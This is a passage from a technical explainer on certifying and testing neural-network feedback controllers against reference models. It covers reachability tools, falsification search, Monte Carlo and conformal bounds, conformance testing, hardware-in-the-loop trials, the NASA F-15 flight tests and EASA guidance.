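The counts are not a ranking, because the tools attempted different versions and sometimes changed the problem. CORA proved the cart-and-pole benchmark only for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified. Immrax assumes that the network acts continuously, which can change the outcome. (The results table marks its attitude-control result as disproved, but the text describes it as verified.)

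In one benchmark, a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units controls a drone with 12 state variables. The drone has to settle near a target altitude within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

Nobody verified the spacecraft-docking benchmark as specified. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit, but the width of the starting set also seems to matter. CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grew enormously over 40 seconds, although the simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach found a proof with half the range of starting velocities.

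How a network was trained can also greatly affect verification time. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The networks have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The earlier Mars lander network is within these limits. But *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) warns that reachability analysis suffers from the curse of dimensionality. A joint system has twice as many state variables, so the lander would go from 6 to 12, the same number as the drone.

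### Has anyone certified deviation this way?

The 12 benchmarks specify sets of states to reach, avoid or stay within, and none of them bounds how far a learned loop strays from a reference loop. Several of the networks imitate another controller, so the two could be compared. The tools can also prove statements about differences. The cruise-control benchmark treats two cars as one system and sets a requirement on the gap between them. All four tools proved that requirement, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

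The closest published work is *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* by Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025). Their controller solves an optimisation problem at every moment, so its reachable set takes a lot of computation to find. They train a network to imitate the controller, compute a box that contains the trajectories of the network's closed loop, and widen the box by a proven bound on the distance between the two loops' trajectories. That bound is on the deviation itself, but it comes from a separate theorem, and they use it to study the optimising controller, not to certify the network.

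*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) describes merging a network with a smaller version of itself and adding a final layer that computes the difference between their outputs. The paper then uses the largest possible difference to help verify the control loop. This bounds only the error between the two networks, so bounding the closed loop's deviation from a reference model also requires calculating how that error propagates through the plant.

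No published tool or paper appears to certify the deviation between a learned loop and a reference model by enclosing the reachable states of their joint system. The components of such a method exist, but nobody seems to have shown how tight the resulting bound would be on a realistic machine.

### Compared with quadratic constraints

In the tanh example, if the network acts continuously, a storage function gives an energy-to-peak gain of about 0.24. When both loops start at 1 and the operator holds the command at 1, the resulting bound on the deviation is 0.34 after one second and 1.07 after ten, while the bound from the joint enclosure never exceeds 0.22.

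For small commands, though, the gain can give a tighter bound than the enclosure. If the starting state and the command are both 0.1, the gain gives a bound of 0.11 after ten seconds, while the enclosure computed for signals within ±1 still allows 0.22. To tighten the enclosure, the engineer has to repeat the calculation with smaller sets.

| | Joint reachable sets | Quadratic constraints in the keep-close method |
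|---|---|---|
| Time covered | Usually a fixed number of seconds | All time |
| Starting states | A bounded set, in which the two loops may start apart | Any shared state where the constraints hold; different states need an extra term |
| Activation | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | Differentiable in the published theorems |
| Controller updates | Can include the hold between updates | The network acts continuously |
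| Looseness | Can accumulate from step to step | Does not accumulate, but one storage function has to fit every case |
| Answer | A band with its own width at each time | One gain, which the engineer multiplies by N |

Some bounds hold beyond a fixed horizon. In the tanh example, if both states are within ±1 and the deviation is within 0.22, all three conditions still hold after the next step, and so at every later step. For loops whose plant model is a network, Cheng and colleagues also prove that some feedback policy bounds the growth of the reachable sets over an infinite horizon. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses contraction theory, which studies how fast nearby motions converge, to bound how inaccurate an enclosure can be.

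Quadratic constraints are better suited than reachable sets to plant errors with memory. A limit on the energy of such an error doesn't limit its peak, so a reachable-set tool needs either a separate limit on the peak or equations for the part of the plant that causes the error.

An engineer can also use both methods on one loop. Reachable sets can cover the first few seconds, when the command changes abruptly and the exact width of the band matters. The last enclosure then bounds the storage function at that time, and the quadratic constraints can bound the deviation after that.

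## Testing closeness by simulation, search and experiment

A proved bound on the deviation covers every command and plant error in the stated sets, but it applies to a real machine only if the machine's plant error is in the stated set. Passing any number of tests doesn't prove the bound, because each test covers only one command on one machine and an untried command may cause a larger deviation. If the deviation in a test exceeds the bound, either the proof contains a mistake or the machine violates one of the proof's assumptions.

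Tests on the physical machine also include effects that nobody thought to model. Suppose an engineer proves a bound for the arm without allowing for delay, and the motor's electronics respond 0.45 seconds late. The proof is still correct for its model, but the arm tolerates only about 0.40 seconds of delay, so it starts to oscillate by itself. A single run on a workbench would reveal the oscillation.

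### How many random runs are enough

In a Monte Carlo test of closeness, the engineer draws commands, starting states and plant errors at random, simulates both loops, and counts the runs in which the deviation exceeds the bound. Let p be the unknown probability of such a violation. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

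p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n runs with no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such runs. If one run violates the bound, the engineer can still show a rate below 0.1%, but needs about 4,740 runs in total and has to fix that number in advance.

Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality and need about 26,500 runs to support their claim. Without it, 459 runs are enough to support the same claim if every run succeeds. Hoeffding's inequality needs more runs because it gives the same margin regardless of the observed success rate.

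The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the conditions of use. A million steps of one long simulation are not a million independent runs, because each step starts where the last one ended. Matching the conditions of use matters even more than independence. With the trusted formula in control, the real arm passes every test with constant commands below half a radian but swings over the top at one radian. If the tests leave out conditions that make up 1% of actual use, no number of runs without a violation can establish that the overall violation rate is below 1%.

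A low violation rate also doesn't limit how large a violation can be. The arm might exceed its bound in only one run in 2,000 and still hit the wall in that run.

### Searching for the worst command

Random commands are unlikely to trigger a worst case that needs several things to happen together. If a command consists of ten independent pieces, and the deviation is large only when every piece is in the top tenth of its range, a random command has one chance in ten billion of causing a large deviation.

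*Falsification* replaces the random draw with a search. For the deviation between two loops, it works as follows:

1. Describe each command by a short list of numbers, such as its height in each second. Add the starting state and any uncertain parameters to the list.
2. Simulate the learned loop and the reference model with the same command and starting state, and record the largest deviation.
3. Let an optimiser use the results so far to choose a new list that may give a larger deviation.
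4. Repeat until the deviation exceeds the claimed bound or the computing time runs out.

Ignoring the simulator's numerical error, the largest deviation found is a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. For the arm under the trusted formula, holding the command at 0.5 radian gives a deviation of about 0.0267 radian. The earlier peak bound for commands within 0.5 radian converges to the same value, so no search over these commands could find a larger deviation.

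The brackets are usually wider. Wang, Weng and Daniel computed both ends of the bracket for their network that balances a pole on a cart, with errors of up to 0.07 degree in the measured angle. Their search doesn't need an optimiser, because the effects of separate errors add up in a linear loop. To push the pole as far as possible to one side at a chosen time, they work out how an error at each earlier step would affect the angle at that time, and give each error the sign that pushes the pole toward that side. In a linear loop this is the worst possible sequence. The network isn't linear, so they design the errors with a linear approximation of it and then simulate the loop with the actual network.

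The designed errors moved the pole by 0.44 degree, and the certificate bounds the movement at 0.70 degree, so the worst case for the linearised cart lies between the two. The 0.44-degree movement is about 29 times the standard deviation of the movements in the random simulation, and the largest random movement was about a sixth of it. An engineer who expects only random sensor noise may reasonably care more about the random result, but it isn't a worst-case bound.

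The same search works for the deviation from a reference, since the simulation can include the reference model and subtract its output.

Abbas and colleagues search for differences between two versions of a system, using the distance that allows small shifts in time. They fix the allowed time shift, guess a limit on the difference in value, and use an optimiser to look for a command that breaks the limit. If it finds one, they raise the limit, and otherwise they lower it. For the two fuel controllers, with a time shift of 0.01 seconds and tests lasting 85 seconds, this narrowed the limit to between 0.7175 and 0.7183. The search found a run that breaks the limit of 0.7175 but none that breaks 0.7183. Abbas and colleagues say that the controllers are close to this degree, but the search establishes only the lower figure, since it could have missed a run that breaks the upper one.

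Another of their experiments shows how often a search can miss a violation. The system switches among 16 modes, and an altered version must never stay in a different mode from the original for more than half a second. They ran 20 searches on each of 15 altered versions, with up to 500 tests per search. For 12 versions, at least one search found a violation, but 7 of the 20 searches on one of those versions missed it. If a single search misses 35% of the time, three independent searches would all miss about 4% of the time, so it is worth repeating a search that finds nothing.

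No search found a violation in the remaining three versions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that those alterations can't affect the requirement, but that conclusion needs a proof. Simulated annealing, the optimiser they used, finds the worst case with a probability that approaches 1 as the search continues, but this doesn't establish how likely it is to do so within 500 tests.

Small benchmark problems would be useful for comparing searches with certificates. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2019) presents a set of loops with two to six state variables and networks of between eleven and a few hundred units. An engineer could add a reference model to each loop, then use a search to find a lower bound on the worst-case deviation from that model and a certificate to find an upper bound.

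### A limit for the next run

*Conformal prediction* uses a set of test runs to calculate a limit that the next run will probably respect. The engineer gives each run a score, such as its peak deviation, and sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. For a probability of at least 1 − δ, the limit is the score in position

l = (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up

With 999 runs and δ = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest score. If all the runs, including the next one, are independent and come from the same conditions, the next score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th. This holds for any distribution of scores.

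*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* applies this rule to a simulated car that must drive past three obstacles to a target area. The network sets the car's speed and turning rate. The reference is a planned trajectory, and a box around each of its points marks where the car is safe at that step. The score is the total distance by which the car leaves the boxes plus its final distance from the target area, so a score of zero means a safe run.

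The researchers simulated 1,000 runs for each of three planned trajectories, with random starting states and disturbances. All the scores were zero. They chose δ = 0.001, for which the rule selects the 1,000th score, so the limit is also zero. They got the same result for one trajectory after enlarging the set of starting states by 10%, 20% and 30%. The random disturbances were up to three times as large as those in the problem statement. (Two of the printed starting points can't be right, because one is inside an obstacle and the other is outside the permitted area.)

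They conclude from this that any new run is certified to be safe at 99.9% confidence. This figure is easy to misread because it is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the 1,000 test runs. If the true violation rate is 0.2%, there is a 13.5% chance that all 1,000 runs stay inside the boxes, and the engineer would then quote 99.9% for a controller that succeeds 99.8% of the time. The average is still correct because, in most other repetitions, at least one run leaves the boxes and the rule gives a limit above zero.

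For this controller, 1,000 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.3%. Each simulated run took about 0.025 seconds, so the 2,995 runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% would have taken about 75 seconds. The paper acknowledges that the network has no formal tracking guarantee and explains that reachability tools don't scale well to this many time steps.

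An engineer could test closeness in the sense of the keep-close method by using the peak deviation as the score. The rule would then give a limit in radians for the next run, but a fraction δ of runs could still exceed that limit by any amount.

### Does the model match the machine?

All the tests so far run on a model. *Conformance testing* checks whether a model and a real system behave alike. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) explain in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* that checking recorded measurements against a model is fairly straightforward, but that it is harder to choose inputs that challenge the model and to decide when the tests are sufficient for a safety argument.

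The model usually includes unknown disturbances within stated limits, so it predicts a reachable set for each command instead of a single trajectory. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a model *reachset-conformant* if, at every step of every test case, its reachable set contains the reachable set of the real system. Safety properties proved for the model then hold for the system. An engineer can't compute the reachable set of a physical machine and has to use a finite number of measurements instead, which can show that the model doesn't conform but can't prove that it does.

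Widening a model's disturbance limits makes conformance easier to achieve but less useful. At the extreme, a model that allows every motion conforms to every machine, so it can't be used to prove anything about a particular one. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) therefore searches for the parameters and disturbance limits that give the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the measurements from the robot.

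The earlier one-state plant shows how such measurements support a proof. Its certificate holds for plant errors up to 0.2|x|. If errors of at most 0.17|x| explain all the measured motion, the measurements are consistent with that limit, but if explaining a later run takes an error of 0.25|x|, the certificate no longer applies.

When a model is reachset-conformant, a bound on its peak deviation also holds for the machine, but a bound on the deviation's energy may not. Suppose the model allows a deviation of 0.02 radian during either the first second or the next one, but never both, while the machine deviates by 0.02 radian during both. At every moment, the model allows what the machine does, so the model is reachset-conformant and the peak bound of 0.02 radian holds. But the deviation's energy norm is 0.028 for the machine and at most 0.020 for the model. To transfer an energy gain, the engineer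 needs the stricter *trace conformance*, in which every complete output of the machine matches a complete output of the model. The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these and other relations and advises on choosing between them.

Trying many different commands doesn't necessarily test many different states. For example, a command that alternates rapidly between −0.5 and 0.5 radian hardly moves the arm. Rausch and Oehlerking would ideally cover the combinations of states that the two systems can reach together, but this is usually impossible because the more detailed system is too complex or its internal state is hidden. They suggest covering the reachable states of the simpler model and also searching for large differences. When to stop testing still depends on assumptions about the application.

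Other researchers try to measure the mismatch as a function of the state and the control action. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network to describe the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) considers simulators with random behaviour and bounds the gap in each state variable with a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer could use such a function to describe the plant error in a closeness proof. But in both cases the simulator stands in for the real machine, so the difference between the two would need a separate bound.

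### From simulation to hardware

Engineers usually replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages, which makes it easier to find the cause of a new deviation:

1. The finished control software runs on an ordinary computer with a simulated plant.
2. In a *processor-in-the-loop* test, the software runs on the machine's own processor, while another computer simulates the plant.
3. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, real components such as motors or sensors replace more of the simulation.
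4. The complete machine runs on a bench, on a test track or in flight.

Tests can also combine physical and simulated parts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes, for example, a physical control unit that processes simulated observations and a real vehicle that interacts with virtual traffic. The review also warns that some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice. An engineer therefore has to repeat each test to find out how much of a measured difference comes from the simulator.

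The processor matters because its calculation time delays each action. In one example, the one-state plant has a network slope of −3.5 and a controller that updates its action every 0.3 seconds. If the calculation is instantaneous, the deviation shrinks to about an eighth of its size at each update. If the calculation takes a full period, each action responds to a state that is 0.3 seconds old, and the deviation oscillates and grows by about 11% per period. This controller would pass a desktop simulation that ignores calculation time but fail a processor-in-the-loop test.

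The processor may also store the network's weights with fewer digits. This rounding changes the network slightly, so the engineer has to either repeat the certification for the rounded weights or include the largest resulting change in action in the imitation error.

To measure the deviation on a real machine, the engineer records the command, calculates the reference model's response to it and subtracts that response from the measured output. If the arm's angle sensor is accurate to 0.005 radian, a measured deviation of 0.030 radian means the true deviation is between 0.025 and 0.035 radian. That is compatible with the proven bound of 0.027 radian, but a measured deviation of 0.033 radian would contradict it. The reference model also has to start from a measured state, and an error in that measurement adds a further deviation that fades after a few seconds.

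### A flight trial with a reference model

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network on a modified F-15. The controller contained a reference model of the desired response to the pilot's commands, and the network changed its weights during flight to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and the model's. A keep-close certificate does not cover this adaptive controller, because it applies only to networks with fixed weights.

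In one series of flights, the control software locked one of the stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail, to imitate a failure. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's adaptation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported for NASA in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft also showed a tendency towards *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

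This kind of oscillation also complicates closeness guarantees. The keep-close method gives both loops the same command, but a pilot chooses each command after seeing what the aircraft has just done. With a slightly different aircraft, the same pilot would give different commands. A small deviation for every fixed command therefore doesn't guarantee that the pilot and the learned loop together will behave like the pilot and the reference. To check whether they do, the engineer has to include a model of the pilot in both loops or let pilots fly them.

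### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024. The paper covers models that finish training before they enter service. Applicants have to define the model's operating conditions, called the *operational design domain*, and show that their data represent them. They also have to show that the model performs well on new data and that its output stays stable and robust throughout that domain. After converting the model for the aircraft's hardware, they have to verify it again. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been preparing a development standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

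For a learned controller, the operational design domain would have to include the sets of commands, starting states and plant errors used in the closeness bound. Violation rates from random tests are meaningful only if the tests cover the same domain and account for how often each condition occurs in service. A closeness certificate could provide some of the evidence for robustness, but the applicant would still need to show, through tests on the aircraft's own hardware, that the certificate's assumptions hold there.
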